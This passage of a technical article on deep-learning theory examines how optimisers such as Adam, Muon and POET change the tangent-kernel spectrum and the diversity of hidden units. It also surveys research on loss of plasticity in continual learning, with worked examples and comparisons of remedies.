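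The matrix theorem assumes a target of exactly the kind that deep products make common, so it need not contradict Peleg and Hein's finding that depth harms Guess and Check. Volume measures how common a function is under a given architecture, and common functions are useful only if they resemble the function to be learned. The result on width is also limited, because it keeps the threshold for fitting the data fixed as the width grows and excludes the ReLU.

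### The same volumes with different starts

The volume of solutions cannot explain some differences in test accuracy. Liu and colleagues' two runs differed by 29 points. Both used the same network, images and loss, so every solution had the same volume in both. Peleg and Hein raised the accuracy of SGD from 83.6% to 96.3% by changing the scale of the starting weights, but this change did not affect the accuracy of random sampling. Volume, like the theorem of Xie, Liang and Song, describes what is typical in weight space, and training from a particular start may end at an atypical point.

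Volume could still explain what happens from most random starts, and Scherlis and Belrose distinguish two versions of this explanation. In the strong version, training is equivalent to drawing weights at random, with a preference for those that fit the data. They think this is probably false for real networks. In the weaker version, the chance of ending in a given low-loss region is proportional to the volume of its basin, the set of all starting points from which training leads there. The weaker version allows for harmful starting points, as long as random draws very rarely select them.

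But a basin in this sense depends on the update rule as well as the loss function, so measuring its volume requires knowing where training leads. When Liu and colleagues added momentum, the same harmful starting point led to a solution with 89.0% test accuracy instead of 56.0%, although the loss function had not changed.

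## How the choice of optimiser changes the kernel and the weights

The update rule affects more than which minimum training reaches. It also enters the equation for the training error. Let $J$ be the matrix whose rows are the output gradients $g_i$, so that $K = JJ^\top$, and suppose an optimiser multiplies the gradient by a symmetric matrix $P$ with positive eigenvalues. For small steps,

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\frac1m PJ^\top r, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{dr}{dt} = -\frac1m JPJ^\top r.$$

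The matrix $JPJ^\top$ replaces $K$, so two optimisers at the same point on the loss landscape can have kernels with different spectra and reduce different parts of the error first. According to *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures* (2026), Kopaničáková and Riccietti's survey *Introduction to optimization methods for training SciML models* (2026) describes gradient descent, Adam and second-order methods with a single formula of this kind.

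In principle, the best $P$ is the pseudo-inverse of $J^\top J$, which gives the Gauss–Newton method. If $K$ has full rank, $JPJ^\top$ is the identity, and every part of the error shrinks at the same rate. But this $P$ has a trillion entries for a network with a million weights, so practical optimisers use a $P$ that needs less memory and computation.

If the kernel $K$ has lost rank, no choice of $P$ can restore the lost rank. When $K$ has a zero eigenvalue with eigenvector $q$, $J^\top q = 0$, and so $JPJ^\top q = 0$. On Boursier and Flammarion's three data points, the remaining error lies along such an eigenvector once the units have aligned. A different optimiser could help only by taking another path before the units align.

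### Adam and the choice of coordinates

Because Adam divides each weight's step by the square root of a running average of its squared derivatives, its $P$ is diagonal. How much this helps depends on how the weights relate to the errors. Consider two linear models with two weights and two examples:

$$\frac{J}{\sqrt m} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{J}{\sqrt m} = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -0.1 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

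In both models, $K/m$ has eigenvalues 1 and 0.01. In the first model, each error depends on its own weight, and a diagonal $P$ with entries 1 and 100 makes both eigenvalues 1. Adam only partly closes the gap between them. If the two errors start equal, the derivatives differ by a factor of 10, so Adam enlarges the second weight's step tenfold and the eigenvalues become 1 and 0.1, up to a common factor. The second model is the first with its weight coordinates rotated by 45 degrees. No diagonal $P$ brings the eigenvalues closer together there, and unequal entries push them further apart.

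The equation is only approximate for Adam, partly because $P$ depends on the gradients and changes during training, so the eigenvalues at one moment do not give lasting decay rates. Adam also steps along an average of past gradients, which may differ from the current gradient, and its steps don't shrink in the usual way near a solution. Without any averaging, for example, Adam moves every weight by the same amount at each step, however small the derivative, so the errors in the first model fall at a constant speed instead of exponentially.

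The limits of a diagonal $P$ can matter in practice. Park, Kim and Hong (2026), in *Coupling-robust accuracy in multiphysics physics-informed neural networks via Kronecker-preconditioned optimization*, studied networks that solve several differential equations at once, with one network per unknown quantity. When the equations are linearly coupled with strength $\gamma$, the largest eigenvalue of $K$ grows at least like $\gamma^2$, so gradient descent must take smaller steps as $\gamma$ increases. With Adam, the largest eigenvalue grows like $\gamma$ early in training. Using a separate Gauss–Newton matrix for each network keeps it at or below the number of networks, because each network then contributes a projection, whose eigenvalues are all 0 or 1.

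Park and his co-authors ran 222 experiments on four systems. Only the combination of SOAP, an optimiser that approximates this block structure, and rebalanced loss terms avoided a collapse in accuracy in every regime as the coupling strengthened. On a nonlinear system, its error grew by at most a factor of 2.3, while Adam's exceeded the researchers' threshold for failure.

### Muon

Muon, which Keller Jordan and others introduced in 2024, works on whole weight matrices. Let $Z$ be the gradient for one matrix, with singular value decomposition $Z = U\Sigma V^\top$. Leaving momentum aside, Muon replaces $Z$ with $UV^\top$, which keeps the singular directions and sets every non-zero singular value to 1.

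Suppose $Z$ has singular values 10 and 0.1. A gradient descent step moves the weights 100 times as far along the first direction as along the second, while a Muon step moves them equally far. In practice Muon avoids computing the decomposition. It divides the matrix by its overall size and then applies the polynomial

$$3.4445\,s - 4.7750\,s^3 + 2.0315\,s^5$$

to the singular values five times. Here 10 and 0.1 both end up at about 0.70. Extremely small singular values do not catch up, since five rounds can enlarge them by a factor of at most 485. One that starts at a ten-thousandth of the overall size ends at about 0.05.

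One can still write Muon's update as $P$ times the gradient, with $P = (ZZ^\top)^{-1/2}$ acting on each column of $Z$ when $Z$ has full row rank. But doubling the residual doubles $Z$ and halves $P$, so the weights move no faster. For this reason, *Task-Driven Kernel Flows* (2026) treats Muon as steepest descent under a different measure of step length rather than as a linear rescaling of the gradient. It also notes that Muon never increases the rank of a gradient. On the three data points, once every active unit responds to all three inputs, the gradient matrix has only one non-zero singular value, so Muon has no second direction to enlarge. Earlier in training the matrix has two non-zero singular values, so Muon could in principle take a path that avoids the failure.

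Theory shows that Muon has a clear advantage on some simple problems. *Preconditioning Benefits of Spectral Orthogonalization in Muon* (2026) proves that, for matrix factorisation, a simplified Muon needs a number of iterations that does not depend on the condition number, the ratio of the target matrix's largest singular value to its smallest. Gradient descent, and Adam without averaging, need a number of iterations that grows at least in proportion to the condition number.

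For ReLU networks, the available guarantee does not show that Muon trains faster than gradient descent. Roy and Chakraborty (2026), in *Training-Loss Guarantees for Muon with Finite-Step Newton–Schulz Orthogonalization*, studied the wide two-layer network that Du and colleagues had analysed. They kept the bound based on the smallest eigenvalue of the original kernel $K$, and proved that Muon's update stays aligned with the gradient well enough to reduce the loss. Muon reaches any target loss $\epsilon$ in a number of steps proportional to $\epsilon^{-1/2}$, whereas for gradient descent the number is proportional to $\log(1/\epsilon)$. The difference arises because Muon's update does not shrink with the gradient, so a lower target requires a smaller step size from the start.

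The same proof covers gradient descent with momentum and normalised steps, so it is not evidence that the equal singular values help. For 1,000 perpendicular inputs and a failure probability of 0.1, the formula requires at least $10^{34}$ units. In experiments with far narrower networks, all 30 runs reached the target loss, and the smallest eigenvalue of $K$ stayed positive.

### Weight spectra under Muon and AdamW

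Muon's users expect it to keep a network from learning along only a few directions. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, tested this on language models with about 16 billion weights, of which each token uses about 3 billion. They trained one model with Muon and another with AdamW, on 1.2 trillion tokens each, and computed the SVD entropy of the weight matrices. If a matrix has $N$ singular values $\sigma_i$, this is

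$$-\frac{1}{\log N}\sum_i q_i \log q_i, \qquad q_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}.$$

The measure is 1 when all the singular values are equal and 0 when only one is non-zero. For singular values of 10 and 0.1, it is about 0.0015. Its average was higher under Muon at every checkpoint and in every group of matrices. At the end of training, the measure was higher under Muon in over 90% of the individual matrices.

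In a separate series of smaller models, Muon matched AdamW's loss with about 52% of the computation. Several experiments count against the simple explanation that this saving comes from the flatter spectra. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied Muon to some parts of a 160-million-weight language model and Adam to the rest. The table gives the validation loss after 10,000 steps for the version with ordinary feed-forward layers.

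| Matrices trained with Muon | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| none | 3.924 |
| attention: query and key | 3.893 |
| attention: value and output | 3.764 |
| value, output and feed-forward | 3.586 |
| all attention and feed-forward | 3.565 |

Muon flattened the spectra of the query and key matrices too, yet using it there barely lowered the loss. Wang and colleagues think this is because the other matrices store facts, roughly as a sum with one term per fact. In the gradient, a common fact's term is larger than a rare one's. If the terms are orthogonal, Muon gives them nearly equal weight, so the model learns rare facts sooner. They tested this on invented biographies of more than 200,000 people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. Muon and Adam both learned the facts about common people well, but Muon did substantially better on people who appeared rarely.

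*Spectrally Targeted Muon* (2026) more directly distinguishes effects on the weight spectrum from effects on performance, using image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. Equalising only the largest singular values of the update produced stable weight spectra, but accuracy, initially higher than with AdamW, later fell below even that of SGD with normalised steps. Equalising all but the few largest singular values nearly matched the accuracy of full Muon.

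The difference between Muon and AdamW may also be due as much to AdamW as to Muon. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026), which trained networks on images altered to mislead them, the layers' average condition number stayed near 5 under Muon and was similar under SGD. Under AdamW it rose to about 50 within 30 epochs.

AdamW does not always concentrate the spectrum either. Beneventano, Abdelmoneum and Poggio (2026), in *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon*, compared AdamW with Muon by stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of them. In a small language model, the stable rank collapsed under AdamW but not under Muon, and Muon reached the lower validation loss. In a small vision transformer, the stable rank did not collapse under AdamW, and AdamW did better than Muon.

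### Flat spectra and diverse units

A flat weight spectrum does not guarantee diverse units. Take $n$ units of length 1 in the plane, half along $(1,0)$ and half along $(0,1)$. The weight matrix has two equal singular values, so its SVD entropy is 1, the highest possible. But the units have only two directions between them, and Xie, Liang and Song's squared discrepancy is

$$\left(\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac14 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac1{16}\right) - \tfrac1{12} = \tfrac{7}{96},$$

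however large $n$ is. For $n > 2$ evenly spaced units, the weight spectrum is exactly the same and the squared discrepancy is $\frac{1}{6n^2}$. The entropy does rule out the worst case, in which every unit lies along a single line. Beyond that, a matrix with $d$ inputs has at most $d$ non-zero singular values, which is too few to describe how thousands of units spread over the sphere. They also stay the same if a unit reverses its direction, although a ReLU unit then responds to the opposite inputs.

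The kernel can be singular even when the weight spectrum is perfectly flat. For example, two units with weight vectors along $(1,1)$ and $(-1,1)$ have a flat spectrum because the vectors are perpendicular and equally long. But both units are active on all three of the inputs $(-0.9,1)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.9,1)$, so $K$ has rank 2 and a zero eigenvalue. An optimiser could therefore keep the SVD entropy at its maximum and still end at a network with a singular kernel.

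Measurements of the hidden layers' outputs relate more directly to the kernel, because the last hidden layer's outputs determine part of $K$. *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026) compared Muon and Adam on the classification of three-dimensional shapes. In one architecture, the last layer's outputs had about twice the effective rank under Muon. Effective rank counts significant directions using the same entropy. The result suggests that Muon produced more varied features, but effective rank depends little on the smallest eigenvalues.

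### Training that preserves diversity by design

Xie, Liang and Song wanted an algorithm that guarantees low discrepancy. Orthogonal over-parameterised training, which Weiyang Liu and others proposed in 2021, comes close. It draws the units of a layer at random, fixes them relative to one another, and learns a single orthogonal matrix that turns them all together. Liu and his colleagues reported better accuracy on new data than with ordinary training.

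Rotating all the units together does not change the angles between them. Xie and colleagues' formula for the discrepancy depends only on those angles, so the discrepancy does not change during training. For 1,000 random units in 50 dimensions, its square stays at about 0.0002.

For a very wide two-layer network whose output weights also train, this is enough to prevent the failure on the three data points. The output weights contribute to $K$ the matrix with entries

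$$\sum_k \max(0, w_k\cdot x_i)\,\max(0, w_k \cdot x_j).$$

If the units are spread evenly enough, turning them all together hardly changes this matrix. As long as no two inputs are parallel, its smallest eigenvalue then stays above a positive bound however far the units turn, and the loss falls exponentially under gradient flow. However, the same argument works if the units stay fixed and only the output weights train, so it doesn't show that the network learns anything useful by rotating the units. The rotation is also quite restrictive, because it can't move one unit towards a useful feature without moving all the others. In 50 dimensions it has 1,225 degrees of freedom, however many units there are.

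*Reparameterized LLM Training via Orthogonal Equivalence Transformation* (Qiu, Buchholz and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the restriction with a method called POET. It writes each weight matrix as $R W_0 Q$, where $W_0$ is random and fixed, and training adjusts the orthogonal matrices $R$ and $Q$. Each weight matrix therefore keeps the singular values of $W_0$ throughout training. Qiu and colleagues report stable training and improved generalisation, and their experiments include large language models.

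This guarantee covers the spectrum but not the diversity of the units. One of the two matrices rotates all the units together, as before, but the other mixes them, which changes the angles between them. In the plane, such a mixture can turn $n$ evenly spaced units into the two clusters along $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, because both arrangements have the same singular values. *POET-X* (2026), a more memory-efficient version, argues that the units stay well spread because random Gaussian weights look the same after any rotation. That is true of rotations chosen independently of $W_0$, but training chooses $R$ and $Q$ using a loss that depends on $W_0$, so the argument doesn't apply to the trained weights without further proof.

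Papers also disagree about how stable the method is in practice. *POET-X* presents the fixed spectrum as a guarantee of stable training, whereas *Pion* (2026) reports that learning two orthogonal matrices around a fixed one makes stability and transfer to other architectures difficult. *Pion* instead keeps the spectrum fixed by changing the update rule. Muon constrains only the updates, unlike these methods and the orthonormal units that Huang and colleagues tested.

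### Different solutions and a common exponent

Razvan Pascanu and others argued in 2025 that optimisers change the kind of solution a network learns as well as how fast it learns, and that researchers should design them with this in mind. The experiments on language models offer some support. When Liu, Su and their co-authors fine-tuned their two models, switching optimisers lowered the score on school mathematics problems, from 68.0 to 64.9 for the model first trained with Muon and from 64.6 to 62.1 for the one first trained with AdamW. On a test of general knowledge, however, the AdamW model did better after fine-tuning with Muon.

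Marjankowska, Modugno and Barucca (2026), in *Characterizing Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Through Hessian Eigenvector Displacement and Localization*, studied the curvature of the loss instead. They trained small ReLU networks on MNIST for 100,000 steps and tracked the Hessian's leading eigenvector. Its direction gradually settled under SGD, but kept changing under Adam until it had almost no relation to its earlier direction.

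The eigenvector also became concentrated on a few weights under Adam. The sum of the fourth powers of its entries, which measures this concentration, was about 0.1, as it would be if ten of the roughly 90,000 weights shared the direction equally. Under SGD, the sum moved towards its value for an even spread over all the weights. One possible reason is that Adam's stability threshold applies to the rescaled Hessian, so training can stay stable despite sharp curvature along weights whose steps Adam has made small. The contrast changed when each step used the full training set, so batch noise probably plays a part too.

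In one model, by contrast, the optimiser changes the course of training but not how fast the best achievable loss falls with more data. Lee, Basil and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Converge to the Same One-Third Optimal Data Scaling*, trained a single layer to reproduce the classifications of a fixed teacher, with fresh examples at every step. They split the loss into a part that remains because the weights are still too small to give confident predictions and a part that remains because the weights do not yet point in the teacher's direction. In a run of $t$ steps with a fixed learning rate, the first part falls like $t^{-a}$ and the second like $t^{-b}$. The exponents were $a = 0.35$ and $b = 0.33$ for SGD, and $a = 0.48$ and $b = 0.08$ for Adam.

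A higher learning rate $\eta$ reduces the first part and increases the second. With $D$ examples in total and a fixed batch size, the model predicts that they scale like

$$(\eta D)^{-a} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \eta^{2a} D^{-b}.$$

The loss is lowest when the two balance, which requires $\eta \propto D^{(b-a)/3a}$ and gives a loss proportional to $D^{-(2a+b)/3}$. The theory also predicts that $2a + b = 1$ for every optimiser, so the loss should fall like $D^{-1/3}$. The measured exponent was 0.341 for both SGD and Adam once the learning rate had been tuned for each $D$. Adam's best learning rate fell like $D^{-0.25}$, close to the $D^{-0.28}$ that its values of $a$ and $b$ imply, while SGD's hardly changed. Of seven optimisers, including Muon, six had exponents within 2.5% of one third. The seventh, which uses only the sign of each derivative, came close only when the batch size was tuned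 as well.

One optimiser can be better than another even when their loss curves have the same exponent. If two loss curves both fall like $D^{-1/3}$ and one is 10% lower, it reaches any given loss with 27% fewer examples. Liu, Su and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fitted language-model loss against computation. The exponents were nearly equal, at 0.052 for Muon and 0.054 for AdamW, but Muon's curve was lower over the range they tested.

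Lee, Basil and colleagues' model also leaves out the mechanism by which an optimiser could change a network's features. The model has a single layer, so its outputs before the final normalisation are linear in the weights and their tangent kernel never changes. There are also no hidden units to align or stay diverse. The optimiser can therefore affect $P$ but not $K$. No one has yet tested whether the common exponent holds in networks where the optimiser affects both.

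## Networks that lose unit diversity when the task keeps changing

Training a network on a long sequence of tasks shows how much the starting point matters. For any given task, a fresh network and one that has already learned a thousand others have the same architecture, data and loss, and therefore the same loss landscape. Only their starting weights differ, apart from any running averages the optimiser carries over. Yet the previously trained network can learn the new task much less well than the fresh one. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. It differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network gets worse at its old tasks. Ordinary training can therefore produce a harmful starting point like the one Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas constructed on purpose.

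### What changes over hundreds of tasks

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), turned ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into a sequence of two-class tasks with 1,200 training images each. A convolutional network trained on each task for 250 passes, using SGD with momentum. Its output layer restarted from zero for every task, while the other layers kept their weights. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), their earlier version of the study, reported that test accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear model.

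They also trained fully connected networks on permuted MNIST, where each task applies a new shuffle to the pixels of all the digit images. Every task is equally hard on average for a newly initialized network, because independent random weights have the same distribution after any shuffle. With 2,000 units in each of three hidden layers, accuracy rose over the first tasks and then fell steadily until the 800th. Accuracy fell less in wider networks, but it still fell in those with 10,000 units per layer.

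In a third experiment, a residual network learned CIFAR-100 five classes at a time. It did better than a network retrained from scratch on the same classes up to 40 classes, but its accuracy was 5% lower with all 100. Earlier training can therefore help at first, with the damage building up later.

On permuted MNIST, three things changed as accuracy fell. The average size of the weights grew. More units became inactive, or "dead", with an output of zero on every example; at a step size of 0.01, up to 25% of units had died after 800 tasks. The effective rank of the hidden layers also fell. If $\Phi$ is the matrix of a layer's outputs, with one row per example, one column per unit and singular values $\sigma_k$, the effective rank is

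$$\operatorname{erank}(\Phi) = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

Five equal singular values give an effective rank of 5, while singular values of 10 and 0.1 give 1.06. The measure mostly reflects the large singular values. With 100 examples, 99 equal singular values and one zero give an effective rank of 99, but $\Phi\Phi^\top$ is singular. For the last hidden layer, $\Phi\Phi^\top$ is the output weights' part of the tangent kernel.

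### Resetting little-used units

Continual backpropagation, the remedy that Dohare and colleagues proposed, occasionally replaces a hidden unit during otherwise ordinary training. For each hidden unit, it keeps a running average of the size of the unit's output times the total size of its outgoing weights. It replaces the unit with the lowest average by drawing new random incoming weights and setting the outgoing weights to zero. New units are exempt for a while because their zero outgoing weights would otherwise make them the next to be replaced. In the 512-unit last layer of the CIFAR-100 network, the method replaced about one unit every 200 steps.

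In a two-layer network, a dead unit contributes nothing to the kernel $K$. Its replacement, with incoming weights $w$, adds the matrix with entries $\max(0, w\cdot x_i)\max(0, w\cdot x_j)$, which has no negative eigenvalues, so no eigenvalue of $K$ falls. The reset leaves the loss unchanged because the outgoing weights are zero, but it moves the weights to a point on the landscape from which gradient descent has more ways to reduce the error.

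Gradient descent does not make such moves itself. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) shows that the weight settings in which units are frozen or exact copies of one another form linear subspaces that neither gradient flow nor SGD can leave. A new task may still revive a dead unit by changing its inputs. In permuted MNIST, a dead first-layer unit is certain to stay dead only if its incoming weights and bias are all zero or negative, though Dohare and colleagues write that any dead first-layer unit stays dead.

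With the resets, the network maintained its accuracy over 5,000 ImageNet tasks and ended slightly more accurate than a fresh network. On the last task, it needed ten passes through the data to reach its best accuracy, while a fresh network needed about 125. The resets also eliminated the loss of plasticity on CIFAR-100. On permuted MNIST, they left almost no dead units, stopped the weights from growing and kept the effective rank high. Because all three improved together, these results do not show which of them mattered.

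### Methods that separate the three changes

Other methods changed the three measures in different combinations. The table compares them with plain SGD on permuted MNIST. Shrink and Perturb shrinks all the weights slightly at each step and adds random noise. Dropout switches off random units during training.

| Method | Dead units | Weight size | Effective rank | Plasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
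| Weight penalty | kept increasing | stopped growing | lower than SGD | lost more slowly |
| Shrink and Perturb | fewer | stopped growing | lower than SGD | almost fully kept |
| Dropout | similar | similar | similar | lost faster |
| Adam | about 60% | similar | large early drop | lost catastrophically |
| Continual backpropagation | almost none | stopped growing | high | kept |

The weight penalty and Shrink and Perturb preserved plasticity better than plain SGD despite a lower effective rank. Dropout did worse than plain SGD, although the two matched on all three measures. Low effective rank therefore cannot fully explain the loss of plasticity.

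Prakash, He and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, tested the same question by rewarding networks for a high effective rank. They used permuted MNIST, the ImageNet and CIFAR-100 sequences, and a simulated walking robot on a floor whose friction keeps changing. The reward preserved plasticity in all four settings when combined with a weight penalty, but in none of them alone. On the ImageNet tasks, the weight penalty alone also failed. These results suggest that diversity matters, but only if the weights stay small.

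Dohare and colleagues found that a weight penalty alone was enough on the ImageNet tasks and that continual backpropagation worked on CIFAR-100, but both methods failed in Prakash and colleagues' experiments. Tuning may explain part of the difference, since Dohare and colleagues found that the weight penalty helped only within a small range of strengths.

### Several routes to the same failure

Units can also die because of the optimiser. When the task changes, the gradient suddenly grows. Adam's running average of the gradient then catches up much sooner than its running average of the squared gradient, because the usual decay rates are 0.9 and 0.999, so its steps are too long for a while. If the old gradients were negligible and the new one is constant, then after $k$ steps Adam multiplies the learning rate by

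$$\frac{1 - 0.9^k}{\sqrt{1 - 0.999^k}},$$

which peaks at about 6.6 after 12 steps. With equal decay rates the ratio can never exceed 1. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, trained a network with default Adam to memorise random labels that they periodically redrew. Training soon diverged and killed most of the ReLU units. A faster decay rate for the squared gradients, together with a larger constant in the denominator, prevented this.

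Loss of plasticity also occurs without such instability. To test whether any movement away from a random start would do the same harm, one study compared gradient-based training with a random walk with steps of the same length. The Hessian's largest eigenvalues grew much faster under training. Unlike the random walk, training also produced gradients that pointed in opposing directions for different examples.

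They then trained 128 reinforcement-learning agents on simple image tasks and regularly measured each network's plasticity by testing how well a copy could fit random new targets. Weight size, the rank of the weight matrices, the rank of the hidden features and the number of inactive units each correlated positively with plasticity in some tasks and negatively in others. Lyle and colleagues took this as evidence that none of these is a robust cause. But a cause need not produce a consistent correlation when several causes interact. For example, they pointed out the following year that weight growth can damage a network until all its units saturate, at which point the gradients vanish and the weights stop growing.

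The same tests also provide evidence about the landscape conjecture. Networks taken from later in training fitted the new targets more slowly, but their losses did not level off at a higher value within the 2,000 steps allowed. This suggests that they were not stuck in bad local minima.

*Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes "zombie" units, which are active on every input and so behave linearly. The aligned units on Boursier and Flammarion's three data points were in this state. Gradients still reach zombie units, so a count of dead units does not include them. Many appear just after the labels change, when the network has to undo its confident old predictions and the updates push a unit's input up, or down, on all examples at once. Leaky ReLU units cannot die in the usual way, but networks built from them also lost plasticity.

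The damage can occur even while the task stays the same. Lyle and colleagues trained networks on fixed random targets with a large constant added, and the networks were then slower to fit new targets. The networks had come to encode the constant along a single direction in feature space, and this component was much larger than the others. Lyle and colleagues combined a weight penalty with layer normalisation, which rescales each layer's signals separately for every example, and this remedy worked in all their classification tests. Dohare and colleagues had found that normalisation made the problem worse, but they used a running version of batch normalisation.

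How abruptly the task changes also matters. When Lyle and colleagues redrew 1% of the labels at a time, performance hardly suffered, but it declined rapidly when they redrew 10% at a time. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) also found milder losses under gradual change, so experiments with sudden switches may overstate the problem for data that drift slowly.

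### The spectrum at the start of a new task

Lyle and colleagues computed the tangent kernel on batches of 64 examples for three networks that had lost plasticity in different ways. One had learned targets with a large mean, one had accumulated dead ReLU units, and one used leaky ReLUs. In all three, the off-diagonal part of the kernel was close to low-rank. Such a kernel can still have full rank. For example, the identity plus a 64×64 matrix of ones has 63 eigenvalues of 1 and one of 65. The large eigenvalue limits the step size, so the error in the other 63 directions shrinks slowly. For this reason, *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) argues that when the next task is unknown, plasticity depends on the kernel's condition number and not on its scale.

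Prakash and colleagues turned this into a threshold. With a constant kernel and a budget of $T$ steps, the part of the error along an eigenvector shrinks to a fraction $\gamma$ or less only if its eigenvalue satisfies, for small steps,

$$\frac{\lambda}{m} \ge \frac{\log(1/\gamma)}{\eta T}.$$

With a step size of 0.01, 10,000 steps and $\gamma = 0.001$, the eigenvalue threshold is 0.069. A network fails the new task if too much of the initial error lies along eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are below this threshold.

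For classification, they weight the kernel by the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's outputs. With two classes, this curvature is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability. It is 0.25 when $p = 0.5$ but only about 0.00005 when the logit is 10. They measured the weighted kernel in a network with 1,000 hidden units, fixed output weights and activation patterns frozen at their initial values. Over a sequence of permuted MNIST tasks, the number of eigenvalues above the threshold fell along with training accuracy.

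This experiment separates loss of diversity from other possible causes more clearly than the paper emphasises. With frozen patterns, the output is linear in the trained weights, so the loss is convex and the ordinary tangent kernel for each task cannot change. The network still lost plasticity, although its units kept their full diversity of responses and the landscape had no bad minima. This is probably because the earlier tasks left it with large, confident outputs that it had to undo first. The weighted spectrum only partly explains the delay, because a confidently wrong output has little curvature but nearly the largest possible gradient, and is slow to correct because it has so far to move.

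In ordinary networks, Prakash and colleagues measured the Hessian at the start of each ImageNet task. Under plain training, most of its eigenvalues collapsed towards zero before the network began to fail. Continual backpropagation and other successful remedies prevented this collapse. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) had earlier linked the failure to a falling Hessian rank. But *A Unified Noise-Curvature View of Loss of Trainability* (2025) reports a network with a weight penalty whose Hessian rank stayed high while its accuracy fell to about 10%. One possible reason is that a weight penalty adds the same positive amount to every Hessian eigenvalue, and this extra curvature only pulls the weights towards zero.

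A high kernel rank is not enough either, because counting the large eigenvalues can miss the ones that matter for the next task. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) constructs a two-layer ReLU network and a task with $n$ perpendicular inputs on which the kernel has $n-2$ equal non-zero eigenvalues. No hidden unit responds to the other two inputs, which are the only ones with non-zero targets. All the output weights are zero, so the gradient vanishes and the network never learns, while a wide enough random network removes nearly all the loss in one step. For $n = 100$, the kernel has 98% of the maximum rank. The example does not contradict Xie, Liang and Song's bound, because the smallest eigenvalue is zero.

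As a better predictor, Wang and colleagues propose the squared gradient divided by the loss, multiplied by a factor that discounts noisy gradients. For the squared loss, the first part is

$$\frac{\|\nabla L\|^2}{L} = \frac{2}{m}\,\frac{r^\top K r}{\|r\|^2},$$

which is twice the average eigenvalue of $K/m$, weighted by where the new task's error lies. They saved networks throughout a sequence of small regression tasks and asked which of two would reduce its loss by a larger fraction over the next 100 steps. Their measure picked the right one in 98% of pairs, compared with 78% for kernel rank, 70% for the effective rank of the hidden outputs and 68% for the share of active units. On permuted MNIST, where they did not compute the kernel rank, the gap between their measure and effective rank was much smaller, at 90% against 87%.

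Kernel rank also depends on the data. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) tracked effective kernel rank in agents trained by random mutation and selection instead of gradients. None of these methods lost kernel rank over time, which fits Dohare and colleagues' view that lasting plasticity needs a source of randomness. But in one environment the rank rose and fell as the room size changed. It was lower in the larger room because a random walk there gave the agent fewer distinct views.

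Low diversity is therefore best seen as one of several causes of lost plasticity. Dead and duplicated units leave fewer directions in which gradient descent can reduce the error, but a network with diverse units can also fail because its outputs are large or its kernel is badly conditioned. Most remedies change both the size and the direction of the weights. A cleaner test would change them separately in two copies of a network that has lost plasticity. The first copy would redraw the directions of each unit's incoming weights and keep their lengths, while the second would redraw the lengths and keep the directions. If only the first copy learned the next task as well as a newly initialized network, lost diversity would be the cause in that case.
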